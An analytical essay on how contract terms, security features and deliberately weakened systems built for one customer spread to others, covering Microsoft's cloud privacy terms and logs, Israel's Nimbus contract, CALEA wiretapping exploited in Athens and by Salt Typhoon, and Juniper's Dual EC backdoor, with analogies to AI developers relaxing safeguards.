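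In November 2019, Microsoft's *Introducing more privacy transparency for our commercial cloud customers* announced new standard terms that "reflect contractual changes we have developed with" the Dutch ministry. Microsoft offered the terms to all its commercial customers worldwide, public or private, large or small, and published them on 8 January 2020.

This case of spread is unusually well documented. The Dutch government had its terms six months before the announcement, and Microsoft named the ministry as their source. Even a small firm in Ohio could then get much the same contract. The GDPR, which had applied since May 2018, was a common cause of both the Dutch terms and the wider change, since Microsoft would eventually have had to deal with other European customers' complaints.

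### Why Microsoft extended the terms

Microsoft's stated reason was that it considers privacy a fundamental right and that stronger protection should benefit customers everywhere. A few months earlier, Microsoft (2019) had pointed out that cloud services let it "rapidly make these improvements available to all customers".

Microsoft was also under pressure from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which checks how EU institutions handle personal data and had been investigating their Microsoft contracts since April. According to the EDPS's *Newsletter (73)*, the assistant supervisor said on 21 October that solutions like the Dutch ones should reach all public and private bodies in the EU, calling this a "short-term expectation". Microsoft made its announcement four weeks later.

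Customers had also begun to organise. The Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security's *The Hague Forum for Cloud Contracting* (2019) describes an August meeting of more than a hundred representatives of European public institutions, who wanted to jointly write standard terms that the largest cloud companies would have to accept. The ministry had published its review in November 2018, so they could all read what Microsoft had been doing. Microsoft faced the prospect of repeating the Dutch negotiation many times with customers who knew how it had ended.

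These pressures explain the change in Europe better than they explain the decision to include everyone else. Outside Europe, Microsoft probably saw more advantages than drawbacks, since it would have one set of terms to maintain and could advertise itself as the only major cloud provider offering them.

### What the wider terms left out

Microsoft said its terms differed substantively from the Dutch contract only where it had to adapt customer-specific changes for a global audience. The EDPS's *Outcome of own-initiative investigation into EU institutions' use of Microsoft products* (2020) gives some reason to think some protections were lost. The EDPS welcomed the January 2020 terms as a significant step towards transparency but found several of them vague. The table compares the EDPS's findings with Privacy Company's summary of the Dutch deal.

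| | Dutch government, May 2019 | All commercial customers, January 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted purposes | Three | "Providing" the service, broadly defined, plus six business purposes of Microsoft's own |
| Profiling of users | Banned unless the customer asks for it | Banned by default, but "personalized user experiences" count as part of the service |
| Data analytics | Banned unless the customer asks for it | Unclear |
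| Recommending products the customer hasn't bought | Banned | Unclear whether the ban on advertising covers it |

The Dutch contract may have changed between the two dates, and Privacy Company worked for the ministry, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. But Microsoft had indicated in 2018 that it did not regard the recommendations as advertising, so a customer who wanted them banned needed the explicit wording that the Dutch had.

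The new terms also nearly failed to cover some customers who had negotiated their own contracts. The EU institutions, with more than 45,000 staff, had signed an agreement in 2018 that incorporated Microsoft's standard Online Services Terms by reference. In January 2020 Microsoft moved important privacy clauses from that document into a new one, which the institutions' agreement did not mention. The EDPS assumed that the new document applied to them but could find no clause stating this.

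The EDPS's larger worry was that Microsoft could change its standard terms whenever it liked, and that those terms might override the ones the institutions had negotiated. Microsoft had just used this power to improve the terms for everyone, but it could weaken them just as quickly. An AI developer could do the same by editing its usage policy.

The concessions from a later negotiation spread less far. In March 2024 the EDPS found that the European Commission's use of Microsoft 365 broke the data protection law for EU institutions, and the Commission then obtained stricter terms. Wiewiórowski (2025), in *Closure of enforcement proceedings in the Commission's use of Microsoft 365*, accepted that the new terms limited data transfers to countries named in the contract and bound Microsoft and its subcontractors to follow instructions. The Commission offered the improvements to other EU bodies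 that buy under the same agreement, according to the EDPS's *European Commission brings use of Microsoft 365 into compliance* (2025).

Ordinary businesses received only some of the Commission's improvements. PPC Land, a trade publication, reported that Microsoft added several of them to its public terms in February 2025, but that the institutions still have stronger wording. Some of the difference may be unavoidable. For instance, the Commission may send data to certain countries for "important reasons of public interest", a justification that an ordinary business would struggle to use.

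### Security logs after the 2023 email breach

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. According to the official US inquiry, the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the State Department caught them with an alert its analysts had written. The alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", searched a log of every access to a mailbox for unusual activity. Microsoft supplied this log only with a premium licence, which the department had bought.

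The Commerce Department had not been paying for the log, so Microsoft had never collected full records for it. Commerce learned of the break-in from Microsoft a week after State discovered it. Microsoft then switched the log on for Commerce, but it recorded only what happened from then on, so the department could not fully assess what the hackers had done.

In July 2023, Microsoft's *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility* announced that standard customers would get detailed logs of email access, and more than 30 other types of record, at no extra cost. Microsoft would also keep standard logs for 180 days instead of 90. Premium customers kept some advantages, including longer storage. The rollout began in September. CISA, the US government's civilian cyber defence agency, announced after a six-month trial with a group of agencies that every federal agency using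 Microsoft's audit service would get the logs, whatever its licence.

Microsoft attributed the decision to growing attacks by foreign states and to its work with CISA and customers. The trade site Petri described it as a response to criticism that Microsoft had withheld logs from customers on cheaper licences. Both accounts are probably right. CISA had been working with Microsoft on the problem for about a year, so the idea came before the attack, but Microsoft announced the decision only days after disclosing the attack.

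The logs differ from the Dutch terms because the State Department had not negotiated for them. It had bought them as a standard paid option, and Microsoft later gave much of that protection to customers who hadn't paid. The link between State's purchase and the wider release is still well documented, since CISA noted that an agency had found the intruders with one of the logs Microsoft was making more widely available. CISA also wanted the change for everyone from the start, so Microsoft did not have to decide later whether to extend a private deal.

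A free log is less useful to a small organisation than to the State Department, which based its alerts on three years' experience of suspicious access to mailboxes. The review board heard that few organisations studied this log in detail. A town council probably has nobody to write an alert like the department's Big Yellow Taxi, but after a break-in it can at least give investigators six months of records. The board wanted cloud companies to stop charging for security logs altogether, and recommended that the whole industry store them free for at least six months.

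### Engineers in China and their American escorts

The Pentagon requires anyone who handles its most sensitive unclassified data to be a US citizen, national or permanent resident. Microsoft maintains its cloud with engineers around the world, including in China. In July 2025 ProPublica revealed how the company had reconciled the two for almost a decade:

1. An engineer in China files a request to do some maintenance.
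2. A "digital escort", an American with a security clearance, accepts it and meets the engineer on a video call.
3. The engineer sends the commands, and the escort enters them into the government's system.

The escorts often could not judge what they were entering. One contractor advertised the job at a starting rate of $18 an hour, mainly requiring a clearance and listing technical skills as preferred. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the scheme, said that if a program called "fix_servers.sh" did something malicious, the escorts "would have no idea". Federal guidelines on maintenance in restricted offices had called for technically qualified escorts.

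Indy Crowley, who negotiated with officials for Microsoft, told ProPublica that the Pentagon had suggested hiring Americans to maintain its cloud directly. He said this would have made the cloud too expensive for the government and called escorts "the path of least resistance". ProPublica found no evidence that an engineer had used the arrangement to attack a government system, though it would be hard to know if one had.

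Microsoft said that it followed the government's requirements and had told the government about the arrangement, that its global staff had no direct access to customers' data or systems, and that escorts received training. ProPublica later obtained a security plan that Microsoft had submitted to the Pentagon, which did not mention operations in China or foreign engineers. Microsoft declined to comment on the omissions. John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer under President Biden, had not known about the escorts. The Pentagon may therefore never have knowingly relaxed its citizenship rule.

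Microsoft confirmed to ProPublica that it had a similar escort arrangement in its Government Community Cloud, which holds sensitive but unclassified information. Parts of the Justice, Treasury, Commerce and Education departments used this service, as did parts of the Environmental Protection Agency. The Justice Department's antitrust division had used it for investigations and lawsuits.

It is less clear that the arrangement spread from the Pentagon. ProPublica found that Microsoft devised the escorts to satisfy Pentagon officials, which suggests that the Pentagon had them first. But ProPublica did not establish when the other service began using them. The civilian departments do not appear to have negotiated the arrangement, and those that ProPublica contacted did not respond. Microsoft said it had described the escorts in its application for federal approval of the service, but would not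 say whether it had mentioned China.

Another good explanation is that the risk came from Microsoft's ordinary way of working, and that a rather weak protection against it spread from the Pentagon. Microsoft ran its whole cloud with a global workforce, so every government customer would have had foreign engineers in some form unless it paid for something else. Crowley recalled that the Pentagon made the most demands of any department. If so, the escorts may have been more supervision than a civilian agency would have got on its own.

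The correction spread faster, and its spread is better documented. Within days of the first report, Microsoft said it would stop using engineers in China for Pentagon systems. A week later, after ProPublica asked about the civilian service, Microsoft said it was taking "similar steps" there. In September the Pentagon banned all its cloud suppliers from using staff based in China and required them to keep records of maintenance by foreign engineers. Amazon's cloud business and Oracle had already said they did not use staff in China for federal customers, and Google said its sensitive government systems had no escort programme. The new rule therefore also applied to companies that had not taken part in the arrangement, though it probably changed little for them.

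### Israel's Nimbus contract

In 2021, Google and Amazon won Israel's Nimbus contract, worth about $1.2 billion, to supply cloud services to Israeli government bodies, including the military. In October 2025, The Guardian, working with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call, reported on leaked documents about the contract's terms. According to this reporting, neither company may suspend or restrict Israel's access because the company has changed its policies or decided that Israel has broken its terms of service, and a company that did so would face financial penalties.

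The effect of Israel's cloud contract terms resembles that of an "any lawful use" term, with Israeli law setting the limits. They go further than the Pentagon's term in that Israel seems to have bargained specifically to stop its suppliers from leaving in protest, whereas an AI developer that has accepted "any lawful use" may still have other grounds for ending the contract.

The reporting also described a secret signal. Israel worried that a foreign court might order a company to hand over Israeli data and forbid it to tell anyone. If that happened, the company was to pay Israel an amount based on the foreign country's telephone code, such as 1,000 shekels for an order from the United States (+1) or 3,900 for one from Italy (+39). The European Commission had a similar worry about Microsoft and addressed it openly, with a contract that requires notice of such demands except where specified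 laws forbid it.

Google denied that it would evade its legal obligations and said that its terms of service and acceptable use policy govern the Nimbus contract. Amazon said it had no process for getting around confidentiality duties in lawful orders. Israel's finance ministry denied that it compels companies to break the law. Google's statement is hard to reconcile with the leaked terms, but both could be accurate if the policy formally applies and Google has given up most of its means of enforcing it. The Intercept had reported in 2024 that Israeli procurement documents referred to service terms adjusted for this contract.

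The terms apparently spread within the Israeli state. The Intercept also reported that two state-owned weapons makers, Rafael and Israel Aerospace Industries, had to buy their cloud services through Nimbus. They would have received whatever terms the finance ministry had negotiated, as US agencies do under a GSA master agreement. Google and Amazon ended up with similar terms because both answered the same tender, so one need not have copied the other. No public evidence shows either company offering these terms to another country, but this contract took four years to leak, so the lack of evidence is only a weak reason to think no others exist.

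Microsoft bid for Nimbus and lost, partly because it refused some of Israel's demands, according to The Guardian's sources. It still sold cloud services to the Israeli military under other agreements. In August 2025 the same three outlets reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers in Europe. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians with its technology. In September its president, Brad Smith, announced that a review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, and that Microsoft had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of the defence ministry. Microsoft's other work for Israel, including on cybersecurity, continued.

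Microsoft could do this because it had kept the right to enforce its ordinary terms, but it was less able to tell when enforcement was needed. Its reviewers examined business records and not the customer's files, and an earlier review, published in May, had found no evidence that the military had broken Microsoft's terms. Like Anthropic when it sold AI models through Google's cloud, Microsoft depended on someone else to discover what the customer was doing.

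Microsoft's withdrawal may not have stopped the surveillance. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 quickly moved its data off Microsoft's servers and, according to intelligence sources, planned to transfer it to Amazon's. If it did, the data went from Microsoft, which could enforce its rules, to Amazon, which had reportedly agreed not to. A customer that already has such a contract has much less reason to fear another supplier's usage policy.

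### Why some terms reach everyone

Technical changes spread faster than contract clauses partly because they are harder to limit to one customer. Microsoft ships the same Office software around the world, so it would have had to build and test a second product to collect less data only in the Netherlands. It made the changes everywhere at once. A contract clause is easier to keep separate, and Microsoft waited half a year before it offered the Dutch wording to other customers. Google and Amazon can keep the Nimbus clauses in one contract indefinitely at almost no cost.

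But cost cannot explain Microsoft's concession on the logs, because the company had been charging more for the premium service and had a commercial reason to keep it separate from the standard one. Microsoft conceded after the public learned that one department had caught the hackers using a record that another department had not paid for. Publicity also worked in the Dutch case, where other customers learned from it what to ask for. Publicity would presumably hurt a company that had promised a customer not to enforce its rules, so both sides have a reason to keep such a promise secret.

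The GDPR helped spread the Dutch terms to other customers because it protects a French bank's employees as much as a Dutch ministry's. Nothing similar obliges Google to give other governments Israel's exemption. Reputation also favours extending protections over exemptions, since Microsoft could advertise its privacy terms, while a cloud company gains little from announcing that a customer may ignore its usage policy. These cases suggest that protections are more likely than exemptions to become official terms for everyone. However, the cases came to light through a government, a breach or a leak, so they are a poor guide to how often companies quietly extend an exemption.

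Secrecy keeps other buyers from demanding a term they have never heard of, but it doesn't stop a supplier from reusing an arrangement in its own operations. Hardly anyone in government seems to have known about the digital escorts, yet Microsoft used them on several departments' systems because the alternative was to hire more Americans. A secret permission that an AI developer gives one agency is probably easy to contain, as the Nimbus terms were. But if the developer devises a cheaper way of reviewing that agency's flagged prompts, it could start using the same method for other customers who never asked for it.

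## Wiretapping functions in telephone networks

In the 1990s the United States and other countries wanted phone companies to be able to tap digital lines under court order, so manufacturers built this ability into the exchanges they sold. In 2004 unknown intruders used this ability to tap the Greek prime minister's phone on the network of an operator that had not bought Ericsson's interception option. In 2024 hackers linked to China copied information about court-ordered surveillance from American networks. When manufacturers build a function that some governments require into equipment that many operators use, intruders can exploit it.

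### The American law of 1994

The *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (CALEA), which the U.S. Congress passed in 1994, requires phone companies to be able to single out one subscriber's calls, intercept them as they happen and deliver them to the government at another location. The companies must also be able to supply "call-identifying information", such as the numbers a person dials. These requirements took effect in October 1998.

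Congress put some limits on the function. A company may activate a tap in its exchanges only with a court order or other lawful authorisation, and one of its employees must take part. It must protect information about whom the government is tapping, as well as other customers' calls. Police cannot dictate how a company designs its equipment. The company doesn't have to decrypt a customer's messages unless it supplied the encryption and has the information needed to undo it.

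CALEA also requires manufacturers to offer phone companies the features they need to comply, at a reasonable charge. A company that follows a published industry standard counts as complying, so companies have a reason to build similar features. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF, 2000), which writes technical standards for the internet, described an "emerging consensus" in the telephone industry about how to build and manage wiretapping features. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator, extended CALEA to broadband providers and to internet phone services that connect with the ordinary telephone network.

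The comparison with AI is limited because CALEA is a legal mandate, not a negotiated concession. A phone company cannot refuse it the way Anthropic refused the Pentagon, and the law covers every American carrier at once, so the function has no first customer to spread from. But a manufacturer that builds the function for one country's operators still decides whether to include it in equipment sold elsewhere. An AI developer that builds a classifier switch for one customer faces a similar decision.

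### How an exchange taps a call

An exchange is the computer that connects one caller to another. In a digital network a call is a stream of data, so the exchange can tap it by making a copy. Prevelakis and Spinellis (2007), in *The Athens Affair*, describe the process in Ericsson's AXE exchanges:

1. A law enforcement official obtains a warrant and presents it to the phone company.
2. An employee enters the number into a management program, which keeps a list of requested taps.
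3. When the phone makes a call, separate software inside the exchange copies the conversation into a second stream.
4. The exchange sends the copy to a phone line that the police use, while the original call continues normally.

The copying software keeps its own list of active taps. The company can look for abuse by comparing this list with the requests made through the management program, since a tap with no matching request is probably unauthorised. Encryption on a mobile phone call does not prevent tapping inside the company's network, because it protects only the radio link to the base station.

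### The Athens taps

Ericsson sold the management program as an option, and Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile operator, had not bought it. When Vodafone upgraded its exchanges in early 2003, the new release included the copying software. Ericsson mentioned this in a letter, so Vodafone could have known. The exchanges could now tap calls, but without the management program, Vodafone's staff had neither the usual means of ordering taps nor a list of requests to check them against.

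In August 2004, days before the Athens Olympics, intruders installed hidden software in three of Vodafone's exchanges. It used Ericsson's copying function to send copies of calls to mobile phones that the intruders controlled. They tapped about 100 phones, including those of Prime Minister Costas Karamanlis and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, and an employee of the US embassy. They also tapped peace activists and members of civil rights groups. Nobody has found recordings, and it is unclear how many calls anyone listened to.

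In January 2005, an update to the intruders' software stopped some text messages from getting through. Vodafone asked Ericsson to find the fault, and on 4 March Ericsson reported that someone had installed unauthorised software. Vodafone's chief executive ordered its removal four days later. This almost certainly alerted the intruders, and investigators lost the chance to locate the phones receiving the intercepted calls. During the investigation, Vodafone also wiped access logs in an upgrade and destroyed visitor records under its normal retention rules.

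ADAE, the Greek authority for communications privacy, fined Vodafone €76 million in December 2006. Greek authorities had opened five investigations, but when Prevelakis and Spinellis published their account in 2007, nobody had established who was responsible.

The copying function is a well-documented case of spread through shared technology. Ericsson had put it in its exchanges to comply with legal requirements, according to IT World Canada's *A case of wiretapping gone awry*, and Vodafone received it in a routine upgrade without buying the interception option. Greece's decree on interception procedures took effect only on 10 March 2005, two days after Vodafone's chief executive ordered the removal. It is not clear which country's rules Ericsson had in mind, so the case shows a danger of such requirements in general rather than of CALEA in particular. Ericsson may have found it cheaper to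 maintain one release than two.

It is harder to say how much the function helped the intruders. They wrote the equivalent of about 6,500 lines of code for an obscure system, and people that skilled might have managed to copy calls without the function. Prevelakis and Spinellis think the missing management program helped the taps go unnoticed for months. But the intruders also hid their changes from the exchange's other checks, so they might have hidden the taps from the management program too. Ericsson's software at least saved them from writing their own code to copy calls, much as an existing weakness in Juniper's firewalls saved work for whoever later exploited it.

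*A Phone Exchange Rootkit* (Spinellis, 2007) reports that the security specialist Matt Blaze saw the affair as evidence that built-in interception functions become inviting targets. Steven Bellovin, another specialist, agreed but put more emphasis on logging and procedures. Vodafone's logging and procedures were poor, and its exchanges kept a record of commands for only five days because billing data needed the same storage space.

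Vodafone ended up with more interception software. It ordered the lawful interception package from Ericsson in October 2005 and received it in November. The new decree probably left it little choice, and the full package at least included the list of authorised taps. An AI developer could repeat Ericsson's mistake by giving every cloud platform the software for turning off its classifiers, but giving the tools for auditing that software's use only to the customer that had asked for the change.

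### What Salt Typhoon took

In autumn 2024, news reports revealed that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese state, had broken into American phone and internet companies. It breached at least nine, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen, according to *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026).

At first, the hackers seemed to have got in by exploiting the wiretapping systems. Axios' *What you need to know about the Salt Typhoon hack* (2024) reported this, and added that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, traced these "backdoors" to CALEA.

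In a later, narrower account, a senior FBI official said that the CALEA systems were not necessarily the hackers' first way in at every company, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024). At two of the companies, the hackers had explored other parts of the network before moving to the CALEA system. The FCC's *Protecting the Nation’s Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) attributes the breaches to known vulnerabilities and other avoidable weaknesses. CALEA therefore may not have made the companies easier to break into, but it ensured that their networks contained a wiretapping system for intruders to find.

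In a joint statement in November 2024, the FBI and CISA said the hackers had stolen customers' call records, intercepted the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied certain information that was subject to court-ordered requests from law enforcement. The FBI (2025) listed the same three losses in an appeal for tips the following April.

Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom hackers likely holding stolen data ‘in perpetuity’ for later attempts* (2026) goes further, reporting that the group used the wiretapping systems to target top politicians' communications. This is plausible because the systems are designed to single out one person's calls. But the joint statement lists the politicians' communications and the court-ordered information separately, and does not explain how the hackers obtained either. There is good public evidence that the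 hackers copied surveillance information, but weaker evidence that they ran their own taps, as the intruders in Athens did.

The surveillance information would be valuable even if the hackers never heard a call. If a foreign spy agency learns which numbers the FBI is watching, it can work out which of its agents the FBI has discovered and warn them or bring them home. The FBI official who described the CALEA systems in 2024 said the systems handle some court orders against foreign powers and their agents, but declined to say which systems used for foreign intelligence the hackers had reached.

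In February 2026 Michael Machtinger, an FBI cyber official, said the government did not know exactly what China intended to do with much of the information. The FBI thinks the hackers will probably keep it indefinitely. In November, Gallagher reported, citing two former officials, that the group had used SS7, an old system that phone networks use to exchange signals, for some early reconnaissance but not to get in. A 2022 report for CISA had warned about weaknesses in SS7, among others, but CISA withheld it from the public for four years.

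Similar information was at risk in the government's own systems. In February 2026 the FBI began investigating a breach of one of its unclassified systems, which stores records of whom surveillance targets communicate with. The intruders probably saw targets' phone numbers, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026). The FBI said the intruders got in through a third party. The Wall Street Journal reported a suspected link to China, which Nextgov/FCW could not confirm.

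The FCC briefly tried to make phone companies do more to protect their networks. In January 2025 it ruled that CALEA requires them to prevent all unlawful interception, which in its view meant taking basic precautions throughout the company, such as fixing known flaws. In November a new majority rescinded the ruling. It argued that the relevant part of CALEA covers only interception within a carrier's "switching premises", and that the FCC could not enforce its interpretation without first adopting rules. It preferred the voluntary measures that companies had agreed to after the attacks, such as faster fixes and tighter access controls.

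The new majority may well be right about the wording, since Congress included the phrase about switching premises. But the narrower reading leaves out the parts of the network through which the hackers reached the CALEA systems at the two victims the FBI described. CALEA requires carriers to have a wiretapping system, but as the FCC now reads it, the law does not require them to secure the rest of the network. Other laws may require this, including some state laws on protecting customers' data.

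### BlackBerry and the next government

BlackBerry's dealings with governments are closer to the AI cases because they involved bargaining. Research In Motion (RIM), the Canadian maker of BlackBerry phones, routed encrypted messages through its own servers abroad, where local police could not easily access them. On 1 August 2010 the United Arab Emirates announced that it would suspend BlackBerry's email, messaging and web services in October unless they complied with its rules. Saudi Arabia threatened the messaging service days later, then relented after reports that RIM had agreed to put servers in the country. India set a deadline of 31 August and extended it when RIM offered partial access.

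Governments pointed to the access RIM had reportedly given others. The Emirati ambassador in Washington argued that his country wanted only the cooperation that the United States and other governments already received. Indian officials argued similarly about access elsewhere. RIM replied that it made no special deals with particular countries. It also said it could not read the email of companies that ran their own BlackBerry servers, because those companies held the keys. The Emirates dropped its threat in October, saying the services now complied, but it did not say what had changed.

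The demands were partly independent. The Emirates made its threat before the reported Saudi deal, and India had been pressing RIM for access since 2008. All three governments expected to be able to tap phones, so they had the same reason to object to a service whose messages they could not read. The reported deals probably strengthened the demands more than they prompted them, because a company that has helped one government finds it harder to tell another that help is impossible.

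Secrecy helped contain the Nimbus terms but probably hurt RIM. Other governments had heard about RIM's deals but did not know the terms, so they could assume that someone else had received more. RIM could have corrected an exaggerated report by publishing the terms, but that would have given every other government a precedent to cite. An AI developer could face the same problem if others heard that it had loosened its filters for one defence ministry.

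### A standards body refuses

The IETF sets technical standards for the internet. In 1999, some of its members were working on a standard for phone switches whose parts communicate over a network, and asked whether to include wiretapping features. The IETF had never done this before, so its leaders opened the question to everyone. In *The IETF's position on technology to support legal intercept* (1999), they asked whether another organisation would specify the features if the IETF did not, and whether the IETF should do the work itself so that the features would be as secure as possible and leave a reliable audit record.

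Nearly 500 people joined a mailing list on the subject, and 29 spoke at a meeting in Washington. Many opposed the features and very few strongly supported them, but a sizeable part of the audience abstained in a show of hands. In May 2000 the IETF announced it would not consider wiretapping requirements when writing its standards.

The IETF took no position on whether wiretapping is wrong, because its members disagreed and a standards body cannot control how people use its work. It gave practical reasons for its decision. Interception laws differ between countries, while the same standards apply everywhere. Ordinary network features already allow a good deal of tapping when users don't encrypt their traffic, and the IETF saw no engineering solution for traffic that they do encrypt. An interception function also makes a system more complex, which makes mistakes more likely, and someone has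 to guard access to it. The IETF concluded that such a function lowers a system's security "even when it is not being exercised".

The Athens taps support this conclusion, because the intruders used a function that Vodafone was not using. They also support designing the function carefully, because the part that kept a list of authorised taps was missing. Bellovin, who stressed logging after Athens, had served on one of the two IETF boards that endorsed the refusal, so he evidently saw no conflict between the two views.

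Interception functions were built into internet equipment despite the IETF's refusal. In October 2004 Cisco, a large maker of network equipment, published its own design for tapping internet traffic. One of its three authors, Fred Baker, had chaired the IETF when it refused. In a note included in the document, the IETF's steering group explained that such designs are specific to a manufacturer and are not a subject for its standards. Publishing the design was consistent with the IETF's policy, which had asked anyone who built such functions to describe them openly so that others could look for flaws.

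The IETF thus left the decision to each manufacturer and each country's law. A manufacturer can follow internet standards and still leave interception out of products for operators that have no use for it. But a manufacturer that prefers to maintain a single version of its software can ship the function to all its customers, as Ericsson did.

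## Weakened encryption made for one buyer or market

In 2008 Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, put a suspect random number generator into its firewalls, reportedly because the Pentagon insisted. Every customer who installed the new software got the generator, and in 2012 an intruder altered it to read encrypted traffic. Of the older cases, this one most resembles an AI developer relaxing a safeguard for one large buyer. Other attempts to weaken encryption for one buyer or market had very different results. Many web servers still accepted short keys designed for export in the 1990s as late as 2015, but the Clipper chip never caught on outside the US government. Apple appears so far to have limited the effects of a British demand to British users.

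### How the Dual EC generator works

Two computers need a secret key to communicate privately, and they make it from random numbers. An eavesdropper who can predict those numbers can work out the key, however strong the encryption is. Computers have few sources of true randomness, so they gather a little and use a program called a pseudorandom number generator to produce many more numbers from it. The program keeps a secret number, called its state, and calculates each output from it. Some outputs become secret keys. Others, called nonces, are sent unencrypted because they only have to be different each time. The generator is safe only if nobody can work backwards from a nonce to the state.

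The NSA designed a generator called Dual EC, whose history and mathematics Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) set out in *Dual EC*. It uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Adding two points on such a curve gives another point, and sP means P added to itself s times. A computer can calculate sP quickly, but nobody knows a practical way to recover s from P and sP. If x( ) stands for a point's first coordinate and s₀ for the starting state, the generator calculates:

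- the new state, s₁ = x(s₀P)
- the output, r₁ = x(s₁Q)
- the next state, s₂ = x(s₁P)

Suppose an eavesdropper sees r₁ in a nonce. The curve's equation supplies the second coordinate, so the eavesdropper knows the point s₁Q, though not s₁ itself. If the eavesdropper also knows a number d for which P = dQ, multiplying the point by d gives

d(s₁Q) = s₁(dQ) = s₁P

The first coordinate of s₁P is s₂, the next state. The eavesdropper can now calculate every later output, including the secret ones. The generator omits 16 bits of each output, but the eavesdropper only has to test up to 65,536 possibilities to recover them.

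Finding d from P and Q alone would be as hard as breaking elliptic curve encryption in general. But whoever chose the points could have picked d first and calculated Q from it, and the NSA supplied the points. In October 2004 John Kelsey of NIST, the US standards agency, asked Don Johnson, a colleague on the project, where Q came from. Johnson replied that it was essentially "the public key for some random private key", and that private key is d. He added that the NSA had rejected another way of generating Q, and that he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. That method would have made it much harder for the designers to know d.

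NIST adopted Dual EC in June 2006 as one of four approved generators. In August 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, publicly demonstrated the calculation above. NIST replied that it had no evidence anyone knew the secret number, and kept the generator in its standard. It withdrew its recommendation only in September 2013, after newspapers reported on NSA documents that Edward Snowden had leaked.

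Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, gave an innocent explanation in 2014. He said the agency had wanted Dual EC in the standard for its own use, and that he had predicted "nobody else is gonna use it, because it looks ugly, it's really slow". By 2013, however, dozens of commercial encryption libraries offered Dual EC, and some customers were using it without having chosen it.

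### The Pentagon's request to Juniper

Juniper's NetScreen devices combined a firewall, which controls what can enter a network, with a virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts traffic between sites such as a bank's head office and its branches. Customers included major banks, nine of the ten largest telecommunications companies and the Pentagon.

By 2008 the Pentagon had told Juniper to add Dual EC if it wanted NetScreen to qualify for certain military and intelligence contracts, according to Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021). Its sources were a former senior US intelligence official and three Juniper employees, who had been involved in the decision or briefed about it. Some of Juniper's engineers were uneasy because they knew of the Microsoft researchers' warning, but the company added Dual EC to satisfy a large customer. The Pentagon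 declined to discuss its relationship with Juniper, and Juniper declined to answer specific questions.

These sources were anonymous and recalling events from 13 years earlier. Their account is still more convincing than the alternative, that Juniper was simply following the federal standard, because the standard offered three other generators that had not attracted the same suspicion. Dual EC was also thousands of times slower than the others, so a maker of fast network equipment had little reason to prefer it unless a customer insisted.

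It is less clear why the Pentagon wanted it. Juniper used its own Q instead of the NSA's and has never explained how it generated that point. If the NSA hoped to read NetScreen traffic, the new Q would have prevented that unless someone had given the agency the matching d. Nobody has shown that anyone knew d. The Pentagon may only have wanted equipment that used the same generator as its other systems, which would fit George's account.

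In October 2008 Juniper included the Dual EC generator in version 6.2 of ScreenOS, the operating system for NetScreen devices, without making a separate version for the Pentagon. A telephone company that installed the release for unrelated reasons therefore also received Dual EC, which only the Pentagon had demanded, if Bloomberg's sources are right.

### How an intruder used Juniper's generator

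In October 2013 Juniper assured customers that it used its own Q with Dual EC and passed the output through a second, ordinary generator, X9.31, before using it. The second precaution would prevent an eavesdropper from seeing the raw Dual EC output needed to begin the calculation.

The second precaution did not work. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, a version of their 2016 paper, reconstructed the code from dozens of ScreenOS releases. The program was supposed to fill a 32-byte space with X9.31 output, using a counter to track how much it had filled. But it first ran a routine that put 32 bytes of Dual EC output in the same space and left the same counter at 32. The program then treated the space as full, skipped X9.31 and returned the raw Dual EC output.

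Checkoway and colleagues found that Juniper had made several other changes in the same release, some of which were also necessary for the attack.

| | ScreenOS 6.1 | ScreenOS 6.2, with Dual EC | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter | Separate for each routine | Shared | X9.31 never runs |
| Renewing X9.31's starting values | Every 10,000 requests | Every request | Every request triggers the fault |
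| Length of a VPN nonce | 20 bytes | 32 bytes | Long enough to reveal the state, which takes about 26 |
| When the device makes nonces | As needed | In advance, usually before the secret numbers | One recorded connection is often enough |

As far as Checkoway and colleagues know, Juniper's own engineers made these changes. Any one change could have been an innocent mistake, but it is striking that they all arrived together with Dual EC. The laboratory that certified ScreenOS against federal standards did not notice that X9.31 never ran.

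In 2012 someone replaced Juniper's Q with another point. According to Bloomberg, intruders had stolen a file of ScreenOS source code from an engineer's computer. Juniper discovered the theft but thought the intruders only wanted trade secrets. They soon returned, broke into a server where the company prepared new releases, and changed Q. Two people involved in Juniper's later investigation and an internal document attributed the attack to APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government.

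From September 2012 to December 2015, Juniper distributed the intruders' Q in its official releases. Someone who knew the matching d could record a VPN connection between a bank and its branch, take the nonce, work out the generator's next state and derive the key. The output still looked random to everyone else, so ordinary testing could not have exposed the change. To confirm that the attack worked, Checkoway and colleagues bought a Juniper device, installed a Q for which they knew d, and decrypted three kinds of VPN connection, each from a recording of that connection alone. Some configurations were safer, including older-style connections protected by a strong shared password.

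No victims other than Juniper are publicly known, but Juniper told customers that they had no way of knowing whether anyone had read their traffic. To fix the problem, Juniper first restored its own Q. It promised to remove Dual EC only after the press covered the researchers' results.

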